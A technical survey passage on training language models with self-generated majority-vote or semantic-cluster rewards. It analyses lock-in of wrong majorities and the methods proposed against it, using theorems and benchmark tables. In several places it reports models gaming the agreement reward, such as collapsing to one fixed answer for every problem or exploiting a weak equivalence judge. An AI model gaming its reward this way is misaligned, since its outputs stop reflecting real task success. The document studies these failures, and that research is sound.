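Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PowerFlow*, prove a stricter theorem without assuming a stable winner. They replace the reward from one sampled vote with its average over all the votes the model could produce, so an answer's reward is its chance of winning. They assume that each update reaches the optimum, that the original model has a single most probable answer, and that every other answer has some probability. The most probable answer then always has the best chance of winning, so its lead keeps growing and its probability converges to 1.

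Averaging over votes makes the early updates smaller. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the first wins 73% of nine-rollout votes and the second wins 27%. With $\beta = 1$, the first update multiplies the odds of the leading answer by $e^{0.73-0.27}$, or about 1.6. If that answer won a single vote, the update would multiply them by 2.72.

The theorem does not cover training on sampled votes, where luck can decide which answer gets locked in. In the same example, the less probable answer wins the first vote 27% of the time. A full update would then raise its share from 0.40 to 0.64 and make it the favourite in the next vote. With smaller steps, each vote matters less, but a series of unlucky votes could have the same effect.

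The outcome also depends on the reference model. The theorems by He and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues measure drift from the latest version of the model, so the measured drift resets to zero after every update. In *Certified Self-Consistency*, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025) work out the optimum when the original model remains the reference. In that case the reward multiplies the odds by $e^{1/\beta}$ only once. With $\beta = 1$, a share of 0.40 would rise to 0.64 and stay there, however long training continued.

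A fixed reference can therefore prevent complete lock-in, but only if the penalty for drifting from it is large. With $\beta = 0.1$, the limit would be above 0.999, which is almost complete lock-in. This may be why the drift penalty in He and colleagues' long runs delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

### A wrong majority or an unlucky sample

Lock-in helps only when the first vote is right. Wang and colleagues give two reasons a vote can be wrong: the model's most probable answer is itself wrong (*population-majority bias*), or the sampled vote happens to miss that answer (*finite-rollout variation*).

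For one problem, let $B$ be 1 if the most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $V$ be the chance that the vote misses the most probable answer. With two possible answers and an odd number of rollouts, the chance $U$ of a wrong vote is

$$U = B + (1-2B)\,V$$

If the most probable answer is right, $U$ equals $V$, and the vote is wrong only by chance. If that answer is wrong, $U$ equals $1-V$, and the vote is right only by chance.

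When each of $m$ rollouts has a probability $\rho$ of being right, the chance of a correct majority is

$$\sum_{j=(m+1)/2}^{m}\binom{m}{j}\rho^{\,j}(1-\rho)^{m-j}$$

The sum covers every outcome in which more than half of the rollouts are right.

| Chance that the result is correct | Model right 60% of the time | Model right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One rollout | 60% | 40% |
| Vote of 9 | 73% | 27% |
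| Vote of 65 | 95% | 5% |

The 60% column is an instance of the jury theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. If jurors decide independently, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict when each juror is right more than half the time, and less likely to when each is right less than half the time. For the model that is right 40% of the time, a vote of nine still produces a correct label in 27% of cases, through chance variation. Increasing the vote to 65 rollouts removes most of that variation and therefore most of the correct labels.

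These figures apply only when there are two possible answers. When a model that is right 40% of the time spreads its errors over many answers, the correct answer is still the most common one, and more rollouts help. The dangerous problems are those where one wrong answer is more common than the correct one.

As the number of rollouts grows, the share of wrong labels approaches the share of problems on which the model's most probable answer is wrong. If that share is 30%, no number of rollouts will raise label accuracy much above 70%. Wang and colleagues include this share in an upper bound on the error of a model trained on the votes with a DPO-style loss. Training on more problems reduces other terms in the bound but not this one. This term therefore limits what they can guarantee, but a trained model may make fewer errors than the bound allows.

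### Why the votes cannot reveal a wrong majority

Suppose a model answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time on each of two problems. The correct answer is A for the first problem and B for the second. Votes on the two problems follow the same probabilities, so nobody could use the counts, or anything calculated from them, such as the winner's lead, to tell which majority is wrong. More rollouts would only give more precise estimates of these percentages.

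Chance variation, by contrast, only creates uncertainty about which answer the model usually gives, and more sampling can resolve it. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan offer a rule that keeps drawing rollouts until it can certify, at a chosen error rate, that the leading answer is the model's most probable one. *CITE* presents another method for certifying the most probable answer and explicitly distinguishes its guarantee from correctness.

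Sharpening makes such certificates easier to obtain. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a reward for a clear lead of the most common answer over the runner-up. After training, their rule stopped after an average of 61 rollouts per MATH-500 question, down from 87, with a limit of 100. The vote's accuracy also rose from 37% to 81% in this experiment. But the rule would certify a wrong answer just as readily if training had made the model give that answer as consistently.

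Agreement can still be a useful guide across many problems. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan found that the winner's lead tended to be smaller on harder MATH-500 questions, and in the original self-consistency experiments, agreement correlated with accuracy. But measuring this correlation requires true answers for at least some problems, and the correlation may not hold for the problems where training is most useful.

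In *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026), majority answers with enough agreement to count as trustworthy were right 87% of the time across all 29,434 problems. On a selection of hard problems, where at most six of eight rollouts agreed, they were right only 69% of the time, so a model trained on them would get wrong labels almost a third of the time.

Nobody can tell from the votes whether the majority is wrong, so Wang and colleagues designed their training method, PC-Dr.DPO, to reduce only the effects of chance variation.

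### Full reward for the same answer everywhere

Because agreement alone earns the full reward, a model can earn it with any fixed set of answers. The 30 problems of AIME 2024 have whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so there are $1000^{30}$, or $10^{90}$, ways to assign one fixed answer to each problem. All earn the full reward, but only one is correct on every problem. A thousand of them give the same number for every problem, which is why Shafayat and colleagues describe an identical response to every input as an optimal policy. Once a model reaches that policy, the reward no longer pushes it to change.

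Their own model ended up this way with the answer 1. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), majority-vote training led a model to converge on a wrong answer, 0.

The convergence theorem does not predict this collapse. Under its assumptions, each problem keeps its own first majority answer, but the answer 1 is very unlikely to have been the first majority on most of Shafayat and colleagues' 17,398 training problems. The majority answer must therefore have changed on many of them, which violates the theorem's first assumption. The theorem also implies that the model would keep its original reasoning for the winning answer, but the collapsed model wrote almost random text. Locking in a wrong majority is therefore a separate failure from collapsing to one answer across problems, although both earn the full reward.

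### What changes when problems share a network

The theorems treat each problem as if it had its own parameters. In a real network, an update for one problem also changes the answers to others. Wilson and colleagues found that a problem's own update accounts for only a tiny part of the change in its output during one step of ordinary training. The formula for the odds therefore leaves out most of that change.

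They divide the effect of wrong votes on an update into *shrinkage*, which makes the update smaller, and *misdirection*, which turns it away from the update that true answers would give. Only misdirection depends on whether the errors on different problems cancel. On the five models they measured, updates from votes agreed with updates from true answers about as closely as two independent updates from true answers agreed with each other. What the model learns from other problems can then make a wrong majority lose its lead.

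Sharpening can also help on one problem while it strengthens a mistake on another. He and colleagues use this to explain why training on their 32 problems with wrong majorities improved benchmark scores. On the benchmark problems, the model tended to be more confident in correct answers, so increasing its confidence helped.

These effects also help explain how models trained with TTRL could beat their first vote, which would be impossible if every first majority locked in. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500. After training, the model still solved about 90% of the problems that its first vote had got right, and it also solved some that the vote had got wrong.

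Training on one problem can harm performance on others even when the labels never change. In an extreme test, He and colleagues took a single vote on each of 1,024 problems, kept those labels fixed, and made 1,024 updates, one problem at a time. Agreement with the labels reached 100%, while accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 fell to zero. Because each update used only one problem, errors from different problems could not cancel before the model changed.

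## Attempts to keep a wrong majority from taking over

Some researchers try to keep training from reinforcing a wrong majority by taking labels from somewhere other than the model's latest vote on the question. Others keep less common answers available, or have the model learn less from close votes. A more basic change replaces the vote with a check that does not depend on how common an answer is.

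### Labels from another wording or a slower copy

One version of *Co-rewarding* uses a separate model, Qwen3-32B, to reword each training question without changing its meaning. The model being trained answers each wording eight times, and the majority answer to each wording becomes the label for the other.

Suppose the original wording of Henry's problem leads most responses to 40, while the new wording leads most to the correct 25. After the swap, responses to the original wording get the label 25, and responses to the new wording get 40. Swapping doesn't make the labels more accurate on average, because they still come from the same two votes. But it does stop training from reinforcing each wording's own majority answer when the two majorities disagree.

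The other version takes its labels from a second copy of the model, called the teacher, which changes more slowly. At each step, the teacher's majority answer becomes the label, and the teacher's parameters then move a small fraction of the way towards those of the model in training. That fraction shrinks from 1% at the start to 0.01% at the end.

A slow teacher keeps sudden shortcuts from being rewarded. In one example from ordinary voting, a collapsed model correctly worked out that 109 + 33 = 142 but gave 0 as its final answer. A teacher that still answered 142 would not have rewarded that 0.

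The table shows accuracy in percent after Qwen3-8B-Base trained on about 14,000 DAPO problems.

| Source of the label | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vote | 78.6 | 50.0 | 11.3 | 91.7 |
| Vote on the other wording | 78.4 | 51.2 | 11.9 | 88.0 |
| Slow teacher | 80.6 | 54.4 | 16.4 | 94.0 |
| Teacher's vote on the other wording | 81.6 | 53.8 | 17.7 | 92.3 |
| True answers | 86.6 | 61.8 | 24.6 | 87.2 |

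Rewording alone did not prevent collapse on this set, although it did on 7,500 problems from MATH. There, the extra wordings seem to have mattered more than swapping the labels. GSM8K accuracy was 89.8% with the original wording alone, 93.5% when the model trained on both wordings with separate votes, and 93.7% with swapped labels.

Training with the slow teacher stayed stable on both sets. The published curves cover about 300 steps, or roughly three passes through the DAPO problems, so they don't show whether the teacher prevents collapse or only delays it. In experiments by He and colleagues, ordinary voting with the best settings lasted about four passes.

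The teacher also has to keep learning. Freezing it lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 80.6% to 78.0%, which fits the finding by Wilson and colleagues that votes from a frozen model give a weaker training signal. Neither version can correct a mistake that the model makes in every wording and that the teacher shares from the start.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for evidence in the answers to other questions. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels a whole set of claims as true or false. It searches for labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another. The score of a labelled set $D$ is

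$$U(D) = \alpha\sum_i \log P_\theta\bigl(y_i \mid x_i,\, D\setminus (x_i,y_i)\bigr) - I(D)$$

The sum measures how well the model predicts the label $y_i$ of each claim $x_i$ when the prompt contains the other claims with their labels. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem that are both labelled true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

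A set of 1,000 claims has $2^{1000}$ possible labellings, so the method can't try them all. It starts with about eight random labels and then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a claim and give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others.
2. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
3. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by $\Delta$, keep the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ shrinks during the search.

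The search can revisit claims it has already labelled and correct early mistakes. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell only moderately when all the starting labels were wrong.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models on the labels. The table gives accuracy in percent on new examples.

| Task | Reference labels | ICM | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this GSM8K solution correct? | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
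| Is this TruthfulQA answer true? | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 |
| Which response is better? (Alpaca) | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 |

On three tasks, ICM came within about a point of training on the true labels. On Alpaca, it did better than training on human labels, but each of those labels came from one person, while the test used the majority view of four people. Part of ICM's advantage there may reflect noise in the individual judgements.

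The researchers also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses and trained a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one whose reward model was trained on human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code. These scores came from a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, so they are only indirect evidence of what people would prefer.

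ICM fails when the model would not naturally apply the desired concept. In one test, the researchers always counted the poem that mentioned the sun as the better of two, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. ICM also depends on the contradiction rule for some tasks. Without that rule, the search on Alpaca almost always gave every claim the same label, much as a collapsed model answers 1 to every problem.

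*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats the pretrained model as the prior that determines which labels are coherent, and argues that it is the best prior available in practice. That supports using ICM to correct isolated labels that don't fit the rest. But if a model makes the same error throughout, the wrong labels may also be the most coherent.

### Rewards for different reasoning

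Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, keep the ordinary vote but try to prevent the responses from becoming alike. Their method, EVOL-RL, uses a separate model to turn the reasoning in each response into a vector, so that similar reasoning gives similar vectors. The novelty of response $i$ is

$$u_i = 1 - \tfrac12(\bar s_i + m_i)$$

where $\bar s_i$ is its average similarity to the other responses on the same side of the vote, and $m_i$ is its similarity to the closest response on either side. The method rescales novelty to run from 0 to 1 on each side of the vote, which gives $\tilde u_i$. The reward is

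$$r_i = \begin{cases} 0.5 + 0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{if the answer won the vote}\\ -1 + 0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{if it lost}\end{cases}$$

For Henry's trip, the six responses ending in 25 would get between 0.5 and 1, with the most unusual reasoning scoring highest. The other four would get between −1 and −0.5, so a losing answer always scores below a winning one, however novel its reasoning.

EVOL-RL also adds a term that favours varied tokens and raises the upper clipping limit so that rare responses with high rewards can gain more probability.

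The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500 without labels and tested it on two other benchmarks. All methods used the same settings, so none was tuned separately. Co-Reward is an earlier form of the rewording method. Each cell gives pass@1 and pass@16 in percent.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.0 / 32.4 | 5.5 / 30.0 |
| TTRL | 10.0 / 28.0 | 7.2 / 29.9 |
| Co-Reward | 13.6 / 25.9 | 10.5 / 30.3 |
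| EVOL-RL | 19.0 / 43.2 | 16.1 / 41.9 |

Zhou and colleagues also measured what share of the problems with a wrong majority had at least one correct response. Between steps 40 and 105, this share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% with TTRL but rose from 45.3% to 55.5% with EVOL-RL. The set of problems with a wrong majority changes during training, so these figures don't track a fixed set.

Rescuing correct minority answers probably explains only part of the improvement. Adding the same three components to GRPO with true answers raised pass@1 on AIME 2024 by 8.5 points and pass@16 by 12.7. A wrong majority could not have affected those rewards, so more varied reasoning must also help training in other ways.

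### How strong a bonus for rare answers must be

EVOL-RL rewards unusual reasoning, but a method can also reward unusual answers. Hwang and Hwang analyse a bonus of $c\log(G/N)$ for a response whose answer occurs $N$ times among $G$ rollouts, where $c$ sets the strength of the bonus.

The critical case is a group that has almost collapsed, with $G-1$ responses giving the leading answer and one giving another. With the vote reward included, each leading response gets $1 + c\log\frac{G}{G-1}$ and the exception gets $c\log G$. The exception gets the higher reward if

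$$c > \frac{1}{\log(G-1)}$$

For eight rollouts the threshold is 0.514. Below it, the leading answer keeps gaining probability despite the bonus.

This calculation assumes that the bonus enters the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In the same group, the standard deviation of the vote rewards is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so dividing by it widens the gap between winning and losing rewards from 1 to $G/\sqrt{G-1}$. A bonus added afterwards has to offset this larger gap.

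| Coefficient needed | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=32$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus added before the division | 0.514 | 0.369 | 0.291 | 0.241 |
| Added after it, to prevent collapse | 1.375 | 0.938 | 0.705 | 0.565 |
| Added after it, to undo collapse | 1.554 | 1.526 | 1.674 | 1.946 |

When the bonus comes after the division, preventing collapse takes a coefficient two to three times as large, and undoing a collapse with 64 rollouts takes one about eight times as large. In the same mathematical model, a higher sampling temperature changes how fast the language model collapses but not whether it does.

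The researchers tested the bonus on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that half of the initial majorities were wrong. After 200 steps without a bonus, one answer had at least 95% of the responses on 66% to 79% of the eligible problems, depending on the run. A bonus of 0.6 before the division reduced this share to below 2% in all six runs. The same bonus after the division had no clear effect. In further runs, the two thresholds were between 0.45 and 0.6 and between 1.2 and 1.8, in line with the theory.

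Preventing collapse removed most of the improvement in pass@1. Compared with ordinary voting, the bonus raised pass@32 from 56.1% to 71.0% but lowered pass@1 from 48.1% to 36.5%, close to the 35.4% before training. When a separately trained scorer picked the best of 32 responses, its pick was correct on 56.9% of the problems with the bonus, 52.6% without it, and 60.3% with the untrained model. The bonus preserved more useful alternatives than ordinary voting did, but the untrained model was still better for this purpose.

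EVOL-RL raised both pass@1 and pass@16, which does not necessarily contradict this result. Hwang and Hwang point out that methods with such gains usually use problems on which TTRL improves accuracy, whereas TTRL did not make the majority more accurate on the problems they selected. EVOL-RL also rewards variety mainly among responses with the same answer, so it need not move probability away from a correct majority.

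### Why the correct minority answer stays behind

Hwang and Hwang also prove that no bonus of this kind can correct a wrong majority by itself. Their theorem covers any training rule that treats all answers alike, meaning if two answers swapped probabilities, they would also swap the pushes they receive. Majority voting has this property, and adding a bonus for rare answers preserves it.

Suppose that 40 starts out more probable than the correct answer, 25. Before 25 could overtake 40, the two would have to become equally probable. They would then receive the same push, so they would stay equal from then on. The equations also determine the past uniquely, so the two must always have been equal. But 40 started ahead, so 25 can never catch up.

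A bonus can therefore keep 25 at, say, 30% instead of letting it vanish, but 40 stays ahead. A stronger bonus narrows the gap without reversing the order.

The theorem doesn't account for votes won by chance or updates from other problems, and either can change the ranking of answers in real training. This happened on multiple-choice questions, where the leading letter sometimes switched after the model had collapsed. Such a switch can just as well replace a correct answer with a wrong one, because the reward doesn't favour the correct answer.

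### Smaller updates from close votes

Wang and colleagues designed PC-Dr.DPO for votes that miss the model's usual answer by chance. It forms pairs from winning and losing responses, as ScPO does, but changes how much weight each pair gets. The loss for one problem with $N$ pairs is

$$\mathcal{L}_x = -\beta_x\log\left[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nu_i^{\,1/\beta_x}\right], \qquad \beta_x = 2\kappa_x$$

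Here $\kappa_x$ is the share of rollouts that give the most common answer, and $\nu_i$ is the logistic function of the scaled DPO margin. This makes $\nu_i$ greater than 0.5 when training has already moved the model towards the preferred response in pair $i$.

A close vote makes $\beta_x$ small, which shifts weight towards pairs with a high $\nu_i$. These pairs produce smaller updates. For example, if two pairs have $\nu_i$ values of 0.8 and 0.4, their weights are 0.60 and 0.40 when the leading answer has 90% of the votes, but 0.80 and 0.20 when it has 25%. The upper limit on update size is almost a quarter lower in the second case.

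The weighting has no effect on the first update after a vote. The reference model is the one that has just voted, so every $\nu_i$ is 0.5 and all pairs count equally. The weighting can matter only if the model makes several updates from the same votes. Even so, replacing $\beta_x$ with a constant lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC (about three of the 83 problems) and from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH-500.

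PC-Dr.DPO also changes how the winning answer is chosen. For each answer, it adds up how much the previous update raised the log-probability of the responses that gave it, and the answer with the highest total wins. This could make lock-in worse, because that update will usually have favoured the previous winner.

Another addition stores the responses to a problem the first time they all agree. If a later vote picks a different answer, the model trains on the stored responses instead. This raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 from 56.3% to 58.4%. But if the stored responses were wrong, the model would train on them even when a later vote picked the correct answer.

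Across six benchmarks and five models, PC-Dr.DPO beat the best of TTRL, Co-Reward and a certainty-based method in 18 of 30 cases and matched it in six. In two of the ties, both on AIME 2025, every method collapsed.

PC-Dr.DPO's lead on MATH-500 was between 0.3 and 2.4 points. The largest gains came on the maths questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, where other methods often lowered scores. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct started at 39.5% and ended at 10.9% with TTRL but at 45.3% with PC-Dr.DPO. All scores come from the end of training, so much of the advantage probably comes from avoiding a late decline.

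Like ScPO's weighting, the method can give a popular mistake more influence than a close vote that happens to be right.

### Checks outside the model

Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence. They contrast rewards based on agreement or confidence with rewards based on results from outside the model, such as the result of running a program or a proof checker.

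An outside check tests whether an answer meets a condition instead of which answer is most common. For Henry's trip, a program could test whether the first 20 miles, the proposed distance and the last 15 miles add up to 60. It would accept 25 and reject 40, however many responses ended in 40.

This removes the symmetry that kept the minority answer behind. Suppose that 60% of the responses give the answer 40 and 30% give 25. Under the idealised update with $\beta = 1$, a reward for passing the check would raise the share of 25 to 54% after one update, 76% after two and 90% after three. A vote would instead cut it to 15% after the first update.

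A check also makes extra rollouts useful on problems with a wrong majority, because they raise the chance that at least one response passes and is rewarded. Under voting, they make the wrong label more certain. If each response has a 5% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one passes is 34% with eight responses and 96% with 64. If none passes, the problem gives GRPO no training signal. Methods that preserve variety can therefore help by keeping correct answers from disappearing before the check can reward them.

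*Co-rewarding* includes runs trained with true answers, which suggest how much a perfect check could add. With the DAPO problems as training data, these runs beat the best runs with self-made labels by 5.0 points on MATH-500, 7.4 on AMC and 6.9 on AIME 2024. With the easier MATH problems, the differences were at most 1.3 points, probably because fewer majorities were wrong. On GSM8K, the slow teacher did better than the runs with true answers.

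A check is independent only if the model's mistake can't enter it. A model that leaves out the last 15 miles might write a program that calculates 60 − 20, and the computer would correctly return 40. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement it received, but not that this statement matches the original question. Yang and colleagues note that rewards based on such checks may still depend on rules or references that people wrote, which brings back some of the work that self-made labels were meant to save. Translation and other open-ended tasks usually have no such check.

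## Rewarding the largest cluster of meaning: EMPO

Open-ended tasks rarely have an outside check, but a vote may still work on them if it treats answers that mean the same thing as one answer. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced EMPO (Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization), which groups rollouts by meaning and rewards each rollout according to the size of its group. The grouping comes from earlier research on detecting unreliable answers.

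### Entropy over meanings

If entropy treats every wording as a separate possibility, a model can look unsure when it is only varying its phrasing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model that names the capital of France as "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over wordings is 0.94. Adding the first two probabilities together, since the answers mean the same, reduces it to 0.33. This lower figure is the *semantic entropy*:

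$$H = -\sum_c p(c\,|\,x)\,\log p(c\,|\,x)$$

Here $p(c\,|\,x)$ is the total probability of all answers to question $x$ that belong to the cluster of meaning $c$.

Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, a test called mutual entailment. "The capital of France is Paris" implies "Paris is a city in France", but the reverse does not hold, so they belong in different clusters. To check for entailment, they used DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned to recognise it. The model's input includes the question along with each answer, because the single word "Paris" implies nothing by itself. The procedure takes the answers one at a time, compares each with one member of every existing cluster, and starts a new cluster if none matches.

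*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) also tests a simpler version that ignores token probabilities and estimates $p(c\,|\,x)$ as the share of sampled answers in cluster $c$. This version worked about as well, and EMPO uses it.

Semantic entropy detects *confabulations*, Farquhar and colleagues' term for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next. When they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. They measured detection with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 and ordinary entropy 0.691.

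This kind of detection takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as giving one answer, because it requires sampling several answers (Kossen, Han and colleagues, *Semantic Entropy Probes*, 2024). GRPO already samples a group of answers during training, so only the clustering adds computation.

### Errors that never vary

A model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looked for such errors by sampling 15 answers to each question and keeping the cases where all 15 meant the same as the model's wrong greedy answer. With Llama 3.1 8B on a set of science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied across samples and 0.46 for errors that did not. The low figure follows almost directly from the definition, since entropy is zero when all samples agree and no correct answer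 can score lower.

Larger models made far fewer of the varying errors but about as many of the consistent ones. Consistent errors tended to differ between models. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen always made that mistake. A second model can therefore provide evidence of a consistent error when more samples from the first model cannot.

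Training a model to lower its semantic entropy can make its errors consistent. Suppose a model gives three different wrong answers to a question, and its high entropy is a sign that they are unreliable. If training makes the model settle on one of them, the answer is still wrong, but the entropy is now too low to indicate a problem.

### What happens to the smaller clusters

EMPO gives rollout $i$ the reward

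$$r_i = \frac{|c_i|}{G}$$

where $|c_i|$ is the number of rollouts in its cluster and $G$ is the number in the group. GRPO then turns the rewards into advantages as usual. Suppose that ten rollouts form clusters of five, three and two:

| Cluster size | EMPO reward | EMPO advantage | Majority-vote reward | Majority-vote advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | +0.96 | 1 | +1.00 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.64 | 0 | −1.00 |
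| 2 | 0.2 | −1.44 | 0 | −1.00 |

Majority voting penalizes all losing answers equally. EMPO penalizes the cluster of three less than majority voting does and the cluster of two more, so a correct minority answer benefits from EMPO only if it is already fairly common.

A large second-place cluster can even gain support. A rollout has a positive advantage whenever its cluster's share exceeds the average reward, which equals the sum of the squared shares. In the TTRL example, three rollouts share a wrong answer, two are correct and five each make a different mistake. The average reward is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.18, and each correct rollout gets 0.2. Its advantage is +0.23, whereas majority voting would give it −0.65.

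The shared mistake still gets +1.38, so it gains more than the correct answer does. EMPO also treats all clusters alike, so by Hwang and Hwang's theorem its reward alone cannot make a minority answer overtake the most common one.

With just two clusters of unequal size, EMPO and majority voting give the same advantages under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. A split of six to four gives advantages of +0.82 and −1.22 under either method. In a tie, majority voting needs an arbitrary rule to pick a winner, but EMPO gives every rollout the same reward, so the model learns nothing.

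EMPO uses a cluster's share as the reward, which raises the chance that two rollouts agree. Like minimising semantic entropy, this concentrates the answers on fewer meanings. Despite the method's name, the two objectives are not identical, because minimising semantic entropy exactly would require the logarithm of the share as the reward.

### Two entropy thresholds

Zhang and colleagues recognised that a model could earn high rewards by becoming confident in a common wrong answer. As a safeguard, EMPO trains only on questions whose semantic entropy lies between a lower and an upper threshold. For ten rollouts, the entropy is 0 if all have the same meaning, 0.33 if they split nine to one, 1.03 if they form clusters of five, three and two, and 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning.

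The upper threshold removes questions on which the largest cluster may be the largest only by chance. The lower one removes questions on which the model's answers already nearly all agree, where more training would add little and could make the model overconfident. If the lower threshold were 0.5, for example, it would remove a question on which nine of ten rollouts agreed. Without the threshold, the tenth rollout would get an advantage of −3, even if it were correct.

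This should make the model slower to settle on a wrong majority answer, though training on other questions can still strengthen that answer. But a question would stay in training if five of ten rollouts gave the same wrong answer, and would be dropped if nine gave the correct one. Zhang and colleagues also left out the penalty for drifting from the original model, because they found training worked better without it.

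### Mathematics, with clusters formed by rules

Zhang and colleagues used EMPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 20,000 problems, with seven rollouts per problem. The model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 30.7% to 48.1%, compared with 46.8% for GRPO trained with true answers. The 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 28.1% to 42.1%, compared with 42.0% for GRPO.

EMPO's lead with the 7B model comes entirely from AMC 2023, where it solved three more of the 40 problems. Without that benchmark, EMPO would be slightly behind, so its lead does not mean that agreement is a better signal than the truth.

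These experiments test a reward based on the size of each cluster, but they hardly test a vote by meaning. A program extracted the final answers and used fixed rules to decide whether two were mathematically equal. It can match 0.5 with 1/2, but this is essentially exact matching with good normalisation. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the cluster-size reward with ordinary majority voting, so the results don't show whether rewarding the smaller clusters helped.

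The main model is the same one that improved with coin-toss rewards, and the EMPO experiment had no control with random rewards. Results with Llama are more modest. The base models failed to converge, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to answers that were too inconsistent at the start. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct improved from 20.8% to 26.3% with EMPO, compared with 27.0% for GRPO. Seven more correct answers on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 account for 4 points of the 5.5-point gain.

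With many attempts per problem, the original Qwen model caught up with the trained one and sometimes overtook it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that EMPO mainly helps the model reach solutions it could already produce, as we would expect if training sharpens the model.

### Free-form questions, multiple-choice tests

A second set of experiments did use a language model to compare meanings. Zhang and colleagues trained general-purpose Qwen2.5 base models on 18,000 questions from Natural Reasoning, a collection that covers subjects such as physics and economics. The models wrote 12 responses to each question, each with its final answer in a box. General-Verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the research group TIGER-Lab, checked whether two boxed answers were equivalent, without comparing the reasoning behind them.

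The table shows accuracy in percent on MMLU-Pro.

| | Original model | Original model with five worked examples | EMPO | GRPO with reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.8 | 35.3 | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.1 | 46.8 | 50.1 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.7 | 51.4 | 58.8 | 59.6 |

EMPO raised the 7B model's score by 18 points, but putting five worked examples in the original model's prompt raised it by almost 15. For the 3B model, the examples did slightly better than EMPO. Much of the improvement probably came from learning how to respond to this kind of test. The GPQA results support this explanation. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, yet the original 7B model scored only 15.9%. EMPO raised this to 28.8%, not far above guessing. There is better evidence of a further benefit for the 14B model, where EMPO beat the worked examples by 7.4 points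 on MMLU-Pro.

Both tests are multiple choice, so they show that training on free-form questions can help a model choose the correct option, but they do not measure whether its free-form answers improved.

The training questions were also easier to cluster than most open-ended tasks. Zhang and colleagues kept only questions with a reference answer of at most 128 characters, and they removed proofs and any question that took Llama 3.3 70B more than 4,096 tokens to answer. EMPO needs no labels for its rewards, but the researchers used reference answers and a stronger model to select the questions.

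### When the equivalence judge is wrong

Zhang and colleagues first tried DeBERTa as the judge for the free-form questions. Its clusters were poor, and the models often learned to exploit the reward instead of improving. Training succeeded only after they switched to General-Verifier, so whether EMPO works can depend on the quality of the judge.

A judge can split answers that mean the same or merge answers that differ, and either mistake can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the cluster of five in the earlier example contains three short answers and two long ones, and the judge fails to match the long ones with the short ones. The clusters now have three, two, three and two members. The two long answers get an advantage of −1.22, although they agree with the majority, and the advantage of the runner-up's three rollouts rises from −0.64 to +0.82. If the judge often makes this mistake,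 the model learns to keep its answers short.

Now suppose that four rollouts are correct and two different errors account for three each. The correct rollouts should get +1.22. If the judge merges the two errors, they form a majority of six, and the correct rollouts get −1.22 instead.

On short factual answers, these mistakes are fairly rare. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that their judge was right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on reading comprehension. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits that found language models to be about 94% accurate as judges. In most of the errors in those audits, the judge treated long-winded refusals to answer as different in meaning.

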